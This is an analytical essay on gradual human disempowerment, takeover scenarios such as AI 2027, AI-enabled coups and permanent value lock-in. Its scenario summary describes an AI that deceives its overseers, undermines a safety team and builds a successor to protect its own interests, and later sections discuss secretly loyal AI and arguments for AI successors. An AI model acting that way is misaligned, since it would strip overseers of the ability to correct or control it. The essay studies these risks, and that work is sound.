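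Oil states are the nearest thing to a test, because a government funded by oil depends less on its taxpayers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has stayed one. So established institutions can probably survive when a government needs its taxpayers less. But oil states still need workers, officials and soldiers, and nobody has observed a state that needs none of them.

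### How a loss in one area weakens the others

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and firms sell more of their output to other firms. Managers lose influence too, because a company that waits for a person to approve each decision loses business to one that doesn't. This pressure starts long before AI can do a whole job. An accountant who refuses to use AI, for example, will lose clients to one who uses it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI agents alone.

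In culture, machines already help to create, pass on and select what people hear and read. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that AI could remove a limit on culture. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, shrank from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation without followers who work or have children.

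A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices, serve in its army and, to some extent, accept its rule. As AI supplies more of the tax revenue, office work and military force, officials have less to fear from people who stop accepting the state's rule.

People can normally use their influence in one area to repair a loss in another. If firms replaced a third of their workers with AI, the dismissed workers might elect a party that promised to tax the firms and support the unemployed. But if those firms supplied most of the government's revenue, they could threaten to leave. Unions would have lost the dues that fund their campaigns, and many voters would learn about the proposed tax from AI systems that the firms built. Elections, unions and news would all still exist, but the weakening of each would weaken the others.

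A small calculation shows how much this matters. Say that each of three checks fails one time in ten (all these numbers are invented). If the checks are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If one failure raises the chance of the next to a half, they all fail with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.5\%$$

which is 25 times as often.

### Absolute and relative loss

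People lose influence in relative terms when their share of wealth and power shrinks, even if they are getting richer. The loss is absolute when they also become worse off, to the point in extreme cases that they cannot get what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues consider both possible.

If human income grows at a rate *h* a year and the whole economy at *g*, then after *t* years people's share of income is their original share multiplied by

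$$\left(\frac{1+h}{1+g}\right)^t$$

Suppose human income grows 2% a year and the economy grows 30%. After 20 years, people earn about 1.5 times as much, but the economy is 190 times as large, so their share of it is less than 1% of what it was. The share halves about every 2.9 years. Most people today would be pleased with 2% a year, and a government that watched only average incomes would not notice the falling share.

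Rising prices can turn the relative loss into an absolute one. Land is limited, and electricity may be scarce for years at a time, so machine-run firms could bid against households for both. If rent and power initially take a tenth of a household's income, and their cost rises with the economy, they take all of it after about nine and a half years. Even as factory-made goods become more affordable, the household can no longer afford a place to live. Whether this happens depends on how quickly energy supply grows and whether governments keep some land for people.

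### An ordinary year late in the process

In the twentieth year of this example, a prosperous democracy holds an election. Few people have jobs, and most live on a payment from the state, which gets nearly all its revenue from AI-run companies. Turnout is high, officials count the votes honestly, and the opposition wins.

The new government has promised to limit how much electricity the AI companies use, because household bills have doubled. Ministers ask the finance ministry's AI system what the limit would do. It replies that the companies would expand abroad instead, and that the state would lose a quarter of its revenue and have to cut the payment it makes to everybody. The ministers get clear, patient answers to their follow-up questions but can't check them, because the last people able to model the economy without AI retired years ago and the universities use similar systems. They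 drop the promise, and most voters agree that they had no choice.

After the election, the government moves money from pensioners to families, keeps the museums open later and appoints a more popular foreign minister. Voters still decide how to divide what people receive, but they no longer affect the total amount or what the rest of the economy is for.

People can lose influence without anyone breaking the law or disobeying a minister. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end human civilisation or human control over it, describes this outcome as formal authority that persists after effective influence has gone. It calls the loss permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

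Delegation alone doesn't meet that condition. Voters today leave interest rates to central banks that few of them understand, but a parliament can change a central bank's goals, and independent economists can advise it on the likely effects. In the imagined country, people still had influence if the government could have limited the companies' electricity and withstood the consequences. They would have chosen not to use that influence, which looks the same from outside as having lost it.

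### What people can measure now

Labour's share of income is the longest-running indicator. The International Labour Organization estimates that workers worldwide received 53.9% of income in 2004 and 52.3% in 2024. Gradual disempowerment would be expected to lower the share, but most of this fall came before AI could do much office work, and nearly 40% came during the pandemic. Trade, weaker unions and the growth of a few very large firms are possible causes. The share could also hold steady for years while AI systems took over decisions, if companies kept employees on to approve those decisions.

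Data on delegated tasks is newer and less stable. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a task or work through it with the model. In August 2025, handing over was slightly more common, at 49% of conversations against 47%. By November, working together was ahead again, at 52% against 45%. Claude users are not a representative sample of the population, and changes to the product can affect these shares as much as changes in people's habits.

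Evidence about officials likewise shows that they use AI, but not whether it changes their decisions. About 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot for three months in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved led to higher productivity. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asks chatbots for a second opinion.

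*Who's in Charge?* comes closest to measuring influence directly. It looks for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, give them value judgements that aren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million Claude conversations it examined. The study distinguishes these cases from deference, because someone who follows good advice has not lost anything. But it examines individuals, and a country could lose control of its economy even if every conversation went well.

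A government agency could test whether its staff still check AI recommendations by planting errors in them, say ten in every thousand, and counting how many the staff catch. A falling count over several years would show that staff were approving recommendations without checking them. The rate at which staff overrule the system can't show this on its own, because it also falls when the advice gets better.

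Nobody has agreed on how far such a number would have to fall before people should worry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders had given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and says researchers could then look for early signs in data collected over time. The current evidence fits the theory, but it would also fit a future in which AI was simply a useful tool.

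### Could owners and voters keep control?

*Position* says little about why the owners of AI would lose out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, argues that they wouldn't. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and if AI systems earn wages, people can tax them. People would also remain the main customers for culture, so AI systems would have to produce what people want.

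The arithmetic supports this objection. If a government takes 10% of all income and shares it among its citizens, their share never falls below 10%, and their income grows as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 30% a year, after 20 years they receive 19 times as much as the whole economy produced at the start. The income-share example ends so badly only because it includes no such tax.

But voters would have to keep that tax in place after losing most of their other ways to pressure a government. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, and although the payment is very popular, the governor cut it by about half in 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed.

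Owners may not be safe either. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued this from English history in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Aristocrats owned most of the country and could see what was happening around them, but they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings went from absolute power to being figureheads. The comparison is only partly convincing. The aristocrats lost ground because other people owned the factories, while today's investors do own the AI companies. The kings also lost their power to other people, so neither example shows everyone losing influence.

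The notes therefore expect power to become concentrated in a few people. A few dozen politicians and executives control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, those systems would warn them that they were about to lose control, and a group that small could agree to prevent it. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. For most people, extreme concentration would differ little from all humans losing power, because an economy controlled by thirty executives is in a sense under human control but still leaves almost everyone disempowered.

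The disagreement is mainly about how strong competition is and how well alignment works. The author's strongest case for gradual disempowerment is a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models. The models don't seek power, but they flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Customers prefer them to blunter models, and over time they adopt beliefs that justify the choice. People who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority.

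The author doubts that this middle level of alignment would last, since millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. If those systems were fairly trustworthy, they would fix the remaining faults. If they weren't, the result would be closer to an ordinary AI takeover. This assumes that someone wants the faults fixed, but a company whose customers enjoy flattery has little reason to make its AI stop flattering them.

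Another suggestion in the notes is to wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to study and correct it. How much time they have depends on how gradual the problem is. If people's share of income halves every 2.9 years, it will fall by about 70% during a government's five-year term, while firms and ministries become more dependent on AI. The Hoover Institution objects to framing the debate as machines against people, and says people are "still driving the story". Kulveit and colleagues could agree that this is true today.

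### Would people fight back?

The sociologist Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and act. He therefore finds the gradual accounts unrealistic, because in them each change reinforces the next and almost nobody resists. His main examples are the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He adds that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI.

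He thinks a uniform worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely because countries differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies. He also proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development. This could happen before any technical breakthrough, and might prevent one.

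The history he cites is mixed. The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made breaking textile machines punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. The Swing rioters also faced executions and transportation to Australia, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers lived among the labourers, needed them at harvest and had hayricks that were easy to burn. A company whose data centre is in another country is much less exposed to that kind of pressure.

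Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and think that AI-run security forces could suppress it. Jedlička replies, fairly, that they treat conflict only in passing. But he also imagines "AI-loyalists" opposing the radicals, which could weaken resistance, because people form attachments to AI companions and workers whose incomes depend on AI would defend it. He concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people might lose influence gradually for a long time before any revolt began. He gives no odds for any of these paths. His argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but doesn't show that people would win a conflict that interrupted it.

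### Whether people ever steered history

In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people misunderstand what they fear, because their descendants would soon have values that seem alien to people now even if nobody built AI. He assumes that human cultures are very flexible, that they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. The default future, he writes, "was never going to be aligned". He adds that most people would have voted against most past changes had they understood what was coming.

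Hanson's argument suggests that people never steered history, though he does not say so. If they never did, they have little influence to lose. The Industrial Revolution is a good test of this idea because it was the largest economic change on record.

The early decades of the Industrial Revolution support him. Robert Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' Pause* that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Most workers could not vote, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted factories. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output, rising 123% while output per worker rose 90%. Allen attributes this change mainly to investment, as early profits paid for the equipment that later made workers more valuable. The rise in wages is therefore weak evidence that anyone was directing the change.

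Laws on working hours are better evidence:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1771 | Richard Arkwright starts his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford |
| 1802 | Parliament limits apprentices in cotton mills to 12 hours a day, but creates no professional inspectors |
| 1819 | Parliament bans children under nine from cotton mills, again with little enforcement |
| 1833 | A Factory Act covers most textile mills, limits children under 13 to 48 hours a week and creates four inspectors |
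| 1844 | Parliament limits women in textile mills to 12 hours a day and requires guards on machinery |
| 1847 | Parliament limits women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day |
| 1867 | Parliament extends the rules to many other industries |

Parliament did not pass a factory law with inspectors to enforce it until 1833, 62 years after Arkwright's mill opened. Some of the improvement would have come without the law. The economist Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that child labour in textiles was already declining before 1833, because of better machinery and rising family incomes. Still, campaigners pushed for shorter hours, and hours fell despite mill owners' opposition.

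The order of these laws is also evidence against a strict version of Kulveit's argument. Parliament protected children first, though they had no votes and the least power to strike. Religious reformers, and landowners who disliked the mill owners, did much of the campaigning in Parliament. People with power sometimes help those they don't need, and some of that goodwill might survive automation. But the campaign also relied on mass meetings by adult textile workers, whom the mills did need.

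British people did not choose industrialisation, but within about two generations they corrected some of its worst effects. Hanson is right that no generation has controlled its descendants' values, but the Victorians could still change what they disliked about the society they had inherited. People would lose this kind of influence in a gradual disempowerment.

They also had a long time to do it, because the 46% rise in output per worker took sixty years. In an economy growing 30% a year with a steady population, output per person would rise by that much in about 17 months.

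### Reserved jobs and other remedies

Some proposals aim to make people better informed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone could have an AI system to represent their political interests. It could read every bill and tell its user which ones would hurt them. Such a system would have helped the ministers in the imagined country, provided its advice was independent of the finance ministry's. But better information wouldn't give people anything to bargain with, so they might only learn sooner about decisions they couldn't stop.

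Bill Gates made a more direct proposal in an essay on 26 August 2026. Governments would designate some jobs as "Human Reserved" and keep them for people even when machines could do them. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reports that he compares them to nature reserves, land that a society could build on but chooses not to. Governments would reserve some jobs permanently, such as childcare and jury service, and others temporarily, such as those of factory workers too near retirement to start another career. He told GeekWire that he had worked through ways to reserve up to 40% of work, using shorter days and earlier retirement to share it out.

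Mohamed Chebaro, a columnist for Arab News, calls the idea bizarre because markets and competition don't work that way. He treats 40% as Gates's proposal, but Gates gave it to Axios as the most he could imagine, "in a very extreme form". The objection about competition is strong for jobs like car assembly, because a country that reserves them will lose sales to one that uses robots. It is weak for jobs like childcare, which parents need close to home, so reserving them doesn't reduce exports.

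Cheating may be a bigger problem for services. A human teacher could read out lessons an AI system wrote, and a juror could ask a chatbot for a verdict. Gates acknowledges he hasn't worked out how to prevent this, or who would choose the reserved jobs.

Gates would also tax robots and AI tokens, the units of text that models process, to reduce the incentive to automate. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* reports that economists received his 2017 robot tax proposal coolly, arguing that it would tax productivity instead of protecting workers. Gates accepts that the tax is inefficient but thinks a fast-growing economy can afford it. The tax would protect people's incomes but weaken one source of their influence over the government. A state that lives on token taxes depends on AI companies for its revenue and needs its citizens less, much like an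 oil state.

The choice of jobs matters as much as the number. Reserving childcare for humans would give people wages and purpose, and spare children from growing up with machines. But a strike by nursery workers wouldn't stop an automated economy, and parents who no longer had jobs could look after their own children. Reserving jury service would preserve a little real power, because a jury can refuse to convict. So would reserving the jobs of soldiers, judges, tax inspectors and the engineers who can shut down a power station. A government that wanted to protect human influence would start with these jobs, even though they employ far fewer than 40% of workers.

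It would also have to keep them skilled enough to do the work without AI, which means paying for training and practice that look wasteful in any single year. The army would be the hardest case. A country that insists on human soldiers could lose a war to one that doesn't, so it would want a verifiable agreement with its rivals to follow the same rule.

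## Sudden takeover and permanent lock-in

Human soldiers, judges and engineers protect people's influence only while nobody can push them aside. In a sudden takeover, an AI system or a small group gains so much power within months or a few years that nobody else can resist it. The best-known detailed scenario of such a takeover, *AI 2027*, has two endings. AI takes control from everyone in one, and a committee of ten to twenty people commands a superintelligence in the other.

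### Before the committee votes

Kokotajlo and Alexander's scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. People at OpenBrain lose the three ways of keeping pace one at a time. By June 2027, most researchers can no longer contribute anything useful, though a few still have better judgement than the models. By September, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed, and the staff barely understand the research. They can still steer because they control the data centres.

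Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. As a result, its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it gives very little weight to people. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against them and asks the company to stop using it.

A month earlier, officials and OpenBrain agreed on an emergency system to shut down any data centre where something suspicious happened. The safety team's findings are suspicious, but the company's leaders want stronger proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when it had alerts but no rule about which ones should end a test.

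After someone leaks the team's memo to the press, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, but a different side wins in each.

### The ending in which AI takes over

| Date | What happens | Who could still have acted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | Any two members of the majority, by changing their votes |
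| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to protect its own interests, and China offers major concessions for a pause | The US president, who turns the offer down |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to officials | Officials, who could still switch it off |
| 2028 | Agent-5 helps run the armed forces and directs the building of robot factories | Generals, who agree to take people out of military decisions |
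| 2029 | The American and Chinese AI systems agree on a joint successor, which both countries install | Probably nobody |
| Mid-2030 | The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Nobody |

Kokotajlo and Alexander name only one deadline themselves, writing that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. That is about two and a half years before the killing, and nobody in the story notices it pass. The economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and the people who predicted disaster look foolish.

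By early 2028 Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so a one-month inquiry would give it the equivalent of nearly 17 years to prepare its answers. The main reason people fail to stop it, though, is that in December, when they could have cut its power, almost everyone with the authority to do so was relying on its advice and saw no reason to.

### The ending in which a committee keeps control

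If the vote goes the other way, OpenBrain limits communication between copies of Agent-4 and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They prove that Agent-4 has been lying, and the company shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but people can follow its reasoning. Safer-1 is also misaligned, and the researchers learn from its faults how to train an aligned successor.

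The delay shrinks OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To protect what remains, the president closes the AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders accept this in return for a place in the project. They were the last outsiders who could have prevented one group from controlling the most capable AI. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, and the AI systems obey its formal decisions over anyone else's orders.

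In April 2028 the project reaches superintelligence with Safer-4. Some researchers beg for more time to check it, because AI systems wrote most of the evidence that it is safe. The project's leaders refuse. This is people's last chance to catch a mistake in its alignment. In this ending there is no mistake, but the leaders don't know that when they decide.

That summer, Safer-4 and China's misaligned AI negotiate a treaty. A jointly designed AI will enforce it, and no later order or retraining can override that duty. Replacing the chips on both sides takes several months, during which either government could still withdraw. China's leaders don't know that their own AI has betrayed them. By 2030 they have fallen from power, and most countries have joined a world government under American control.

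The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but Kokotajlo and Alexander think a committee with so much power must eventually either hand control to an institution such as Congress or end democracy in practice. They consider both outcomes plausible. Members who wanted to share power could warn Congress while the committee was still divided, but Congress could do little once the committee had united against sharing power.

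### How far to trust the story

A scenario with this many steps is unlikely to come true in detail, so its value depends on whether each step is believable. The hardest step to believe in the first ending is that AI systems deceive the American and Chinese governments for more than two years without one serious mistake. OpenAI's agents set off several alerts in 2026, and Go programs that beat every professional still had a weakness that amateurs could exploit. But Kokotajlo and Alexander think it quite plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no vote.

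The December deadline also reflects a judgement about what people would be willing to do. In early 2028 people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and a determined government could probably shut the data centres down. That becomes much harder by the end of the year, when the new factories are making a million robots a month.

Kokotajlo and Alexander recommend neither ending, and they say the second relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment. In 2026 their team published its preferred course, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a verified agreement between the US and China that bans runaway intelligence explosions and delays superintelligence until 2040. People would spend about a decade on alignment, spread the power of AI widely and keep the process reversible. In Axios' *First look* (2026), team member Thomas Larsen contrasts developing AI over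 about a decade with doing it in "just a single year".

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Solving alignment doesn't remove the danger of people using AI to seize power, because someone planning a coup would want a perfectly obedient AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats takeover by people as a separate risk from takeover by AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could let a small group seize power without other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit refused an order to storm the Russian parliament building, which machines trained to obey the plotters would have carried out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

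Suppose a coup needs 50 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The plotters then succeed with probability

$$0.95^{50} \approx 8\%$$

If AI does the work of 45 of them, only five people still have to cooperate, and the probability that they all do rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. These numbers are invented. Real refusals are also not independent, since one soldier's refusal encourages others, which makes the need for human cooperation an even better safeguard and its loss more serious.

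Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could replace this cooperation:

- A head of state or company could openly make AI systems loyal to them personally, in place of the law or the institution.
- Somebody involved in building AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the systems it helps to build.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan better than everyone else.

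Developers could also train AI to refuse to help with a takeover. Kokotajlo and Alexander suggest that in a constitutional crisis, military AI could follow its best interpretation of the law, or stand aside and leave the matter to human soldiers. Such a system might be harder to bribe or frighten than a person, but somebody would still have to write and check its instructions. In the second ending, every committee member can read the others' conversations with the AI. This makes it hard for members to plot against one another, but they could still conspire against everyone else.

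Spreading power more widely would help with that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. However, wider access would also let more people misuse AI.

One reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented on the forum LessWrong that a coup by people would also make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power and could hardly ask other people to monitor it. If the AI had its own goals, it could keep the power for itself.

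### The argument that power could become permanent

Every dictatorship in history either has ended or is still fairly young. Dictators die, their heirs want something different, supporters turn against them, or rivals defeat them. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence could remove these causes of change. They claim it would be technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. *What is lock-in?* cites Riedel's definition that values are locked in when a single agency makes the highest-level decisions for the world and its values never change.

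The argument has three main premises:

1. People can copy a digital mind exactly. A ruler's child may disagree with the ruler, but an exact copy of an AI starts with the same values and never grows old.
2. Computers can detect and correct errors in stored values, so the values don't drift.
3. A dominant power can prevent rivals from becoming strong enough to overthrow it.

If all three hold, the rulers don't die, their successors don't change their minds, and nobody can remove them.

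Permanent lock-in would require extraordinary reliability. A regime with an even chance of lasting 300 years has about a 1 in 430 chance of collapsing in any given year. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million, which is about 3,300 times lower.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists technologies that might help a regime last. Besides automated armies and officials, these include surveillance and accurate lie detectors, which would expose disloyal people, and AI with permanent values. Commitment technology could bind future rulers to an agreement, as the treaty does in *AI 2027*. A world government using these tools would also have no foreign rivals.

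### Testing the premises

The copying premise is the strongest, because AI companies already run thousands of identical copies of a model. But the argument also depends on AI one day being able to do everything a government needs.

Error correction is also reliable, as far as it goes. Suppose a government stores nine copies of a mind, each with 10¹⁵ bits, and compares them once a year. If any bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, a majority vote goes wrong only when the same bit flips in at least five copies. The chance of even one uncorrected error in a million years is about

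$$10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times \binom{9}{5} \times (10^{-6})^5 \approx 10^{-7}$$

or roughly one in ten million. With eleven copies, the values would very probably survive for a trillion years. All these figures are assumptions, and they treat errors as independent. A faulty update installed on every copy at once would defeat the vote, and so would sabotage.

But preserving the data doesn't settle how to apply it. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and judges still disagree about what the phrase covers. Storing a whole mind instead of a text would help, because the government could start a fresh copy whenever a new question arose. But a mind stored in 2035 would need a long briefing before it could judge a dispute in the year 5000, and whoever gave the briefing could influence the answer.

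Developers also have to get the intended values into the AI before they can preserve them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that people can't permanently impose values on a true digital agent. An agent able to delete the values would keep them only if it identified with them, as people do with their own. This is a good objection to the idea that a ruler could lock in any values they like, but a weaker one to lock-in in general, because an AI that holds values has a reason to protect them. Agent-4, for example, never adopts the values OpenBrain wanted, and its own values end up shaping the world.

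The premise about a dominant power is the weakest. If several powers remain, those that adapt fastest may outgrow the ones that insist on fixed values. A dominant power would have to prevent this everywhere and never weaken through its own mistakes. If it expanded into space, its distant colonies would have to govern themselves without ever changing their values, because a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years. Powers might avoid competing by agreeing to let one AI enforce a treaty, but each would have to trust an AI that it could never replace.

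In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

*AGI and lock-in* is mostly about what would be feasible, which may not be likely. Somebody would have to want permanent rule and win enough power to impose it before others could respond. But a regime that lasted a thousand years rather than a million could still be terrible, because it would outlive everyone now alive and dozens of later generations. Not all lock-in would be bad, since many people would gladly make a ban on slavery permanent.

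### Extinction, disempowerment and recovery

The two endings of *AI 2027* leave people in very different situations, and a forecast that calls both a "catastrophe" hides the difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes several outcomes:

| Outcome | Are people alive? | Can they recover? | Example in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | First ending, after 2030 |
| Permanent collapse of civilisation | Yes | No | None |
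| Permanent disempowerment | Yes, perhaps in comfort | No | First ending, 2028 to 2030; second ending, for most people, if the committee keeps power |
| Recoverable loss | Yes | Yes | Second ending, if the committee gives up power |

Extinction and permanent disempowerment need different evidence. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so something that destroyed governments and power grids might still leave survivors who could rebuild. Anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors too. In the first ending, an AI with an army of drones hunts them down. Someone arguing that disempowerment would be permanent needs the premises about lock-in to explain why people could never regain their influence.

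The analysis also separates outcomes that follow a global catastrophe from those that don't:

$$p = p_{\text{cat}}\,(1 - Q) + p_{\text{quiet}}$$

Here *p* is the total chance of a permanent loss, *p*cat is the chance of a catastrophe, *Q* is the chance of avoiding permanent loss after one, and *p*quiet is the chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe. To take invented numbers, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, *Q* is 80% and the quiet risk is 3%, the total is 2% + 3% = 5%. In this example, anyone who prepared only for catastrophes would miss more than half of the risk. The quiet risk includes gradual disempowerment, but also a committee taking permanent control without violence.

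Influence that people have but don't use looks the same from outside as influence they have lost, so it may be impossible to tell at the time whether a loss is permanent or reversible. The surest test is for people to make a change the AI recommends against and see whether it lasts. But a system that was pretending to be under control could allow small changes, so the test would have to involve something important.

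### Is it bad in itself to lose influence?

Most people would agree that the first ending, in which everyone dies, is terrible. They disagree more about a future in which people live well but no longer decide anything important.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which need not kill anyone. Civilisation could last for a very long time and become far better than it is, and a permanent loss of control would rule out most of those futures. The strongest part of this case is that lock-in would make moral mistakes permanent. Many educated people in 1700 thought slavery was acceptable. If somebody had locked in the best opinions of that year, nobody could have corrected them, however kind the rulers were. People today are probably wrong about something equally serious, and they need to be able to change course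 when they discover it.

Ord's argument doesn't require the people who reach that future to be biologically human, because for this purpose he counts new kinds of moral agents that humanity might create as part of humanity. This raises the question of whether AI could be a worthy heir.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks people should prepare for AI successors and welcome them. His argument that they are coming has four steps:

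1. No single authority runs the world, so nobody can stop everyone from developing AI.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton argues separately that succession would be good, which the points above don't show. People made these minds, as parents have children, and could take pride in what they achieve. Parents don't usually think the future is ruined because their children will one day run it. If a greater mind could think, value things and flourish, keeping it permanently obedient because it isn't human would be hard to justify.

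Robin Hanson agrees in part. He also regards AI systems as descendants, or "mind children", a phrase he takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He expects human descendants to develop alien values anyway, so he sees no good reason to accept strange biological descendants but reject strange artificial ones. His argument is about what people should expect and tolerate, and it doesn't require them to hurry the change along or accept a violent one.

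The comparison with children is weakest on consciousness. Parents can be sure that their children will feel joy and pain, but nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything. If they don't, a galaxy full of brilliant machines might contain nobody who enjoys it. Agent-4's ideal world in the first ending, a planet of laboratories doing research forever, might be an example. Even if AI systems are conscious, welcoming them doesn't require people to give up their own place, just as parents who welcome children still expect to grow old without being killed for their land.

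Another defence of losing influence does not involve AI successors. An AI might cure diseases, prevent wars and let people live as they like, but never let them take back control. Almost nobody today has a noticeable effect on world history, and most people care much more about their health, families, friends and work. Under such an AI, they would keep all of these and live longer. Human control of history has also included the slave trade and two world wars. On this view, influence is valuable only because it helps people get good lives, so they no longer need it once something else provides good lives more reliably.

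A reply could draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could become cruel and the slave could do nothing about it. People under a benevolent AI would be in the same position. A defender could answer that the AI, unlike a master, will never change, but then its mistakes would be permanent too, which is Ord's objection.

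Each individual would lose very little influence under such an AI, but humanity would lose its ability to correct mistakes. If the AI's values were certainly right, that ability would have little practical use. As long as anyone doubts them, a reversible arrangement is better, other things being equal, because people could enjoy the same cures and peace and still change their minds. Even someone who hopes for AI successors could prefer to hand over power in stages that people can undo.

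Letting people take back control from an AI carries a risk, since they could use that control badly. They might remove the AI from power in a panic or restart an arms race that it had ended. The case for permanent rule by a kind AI depends on this risk being greater than the risk that the AI is wrong.
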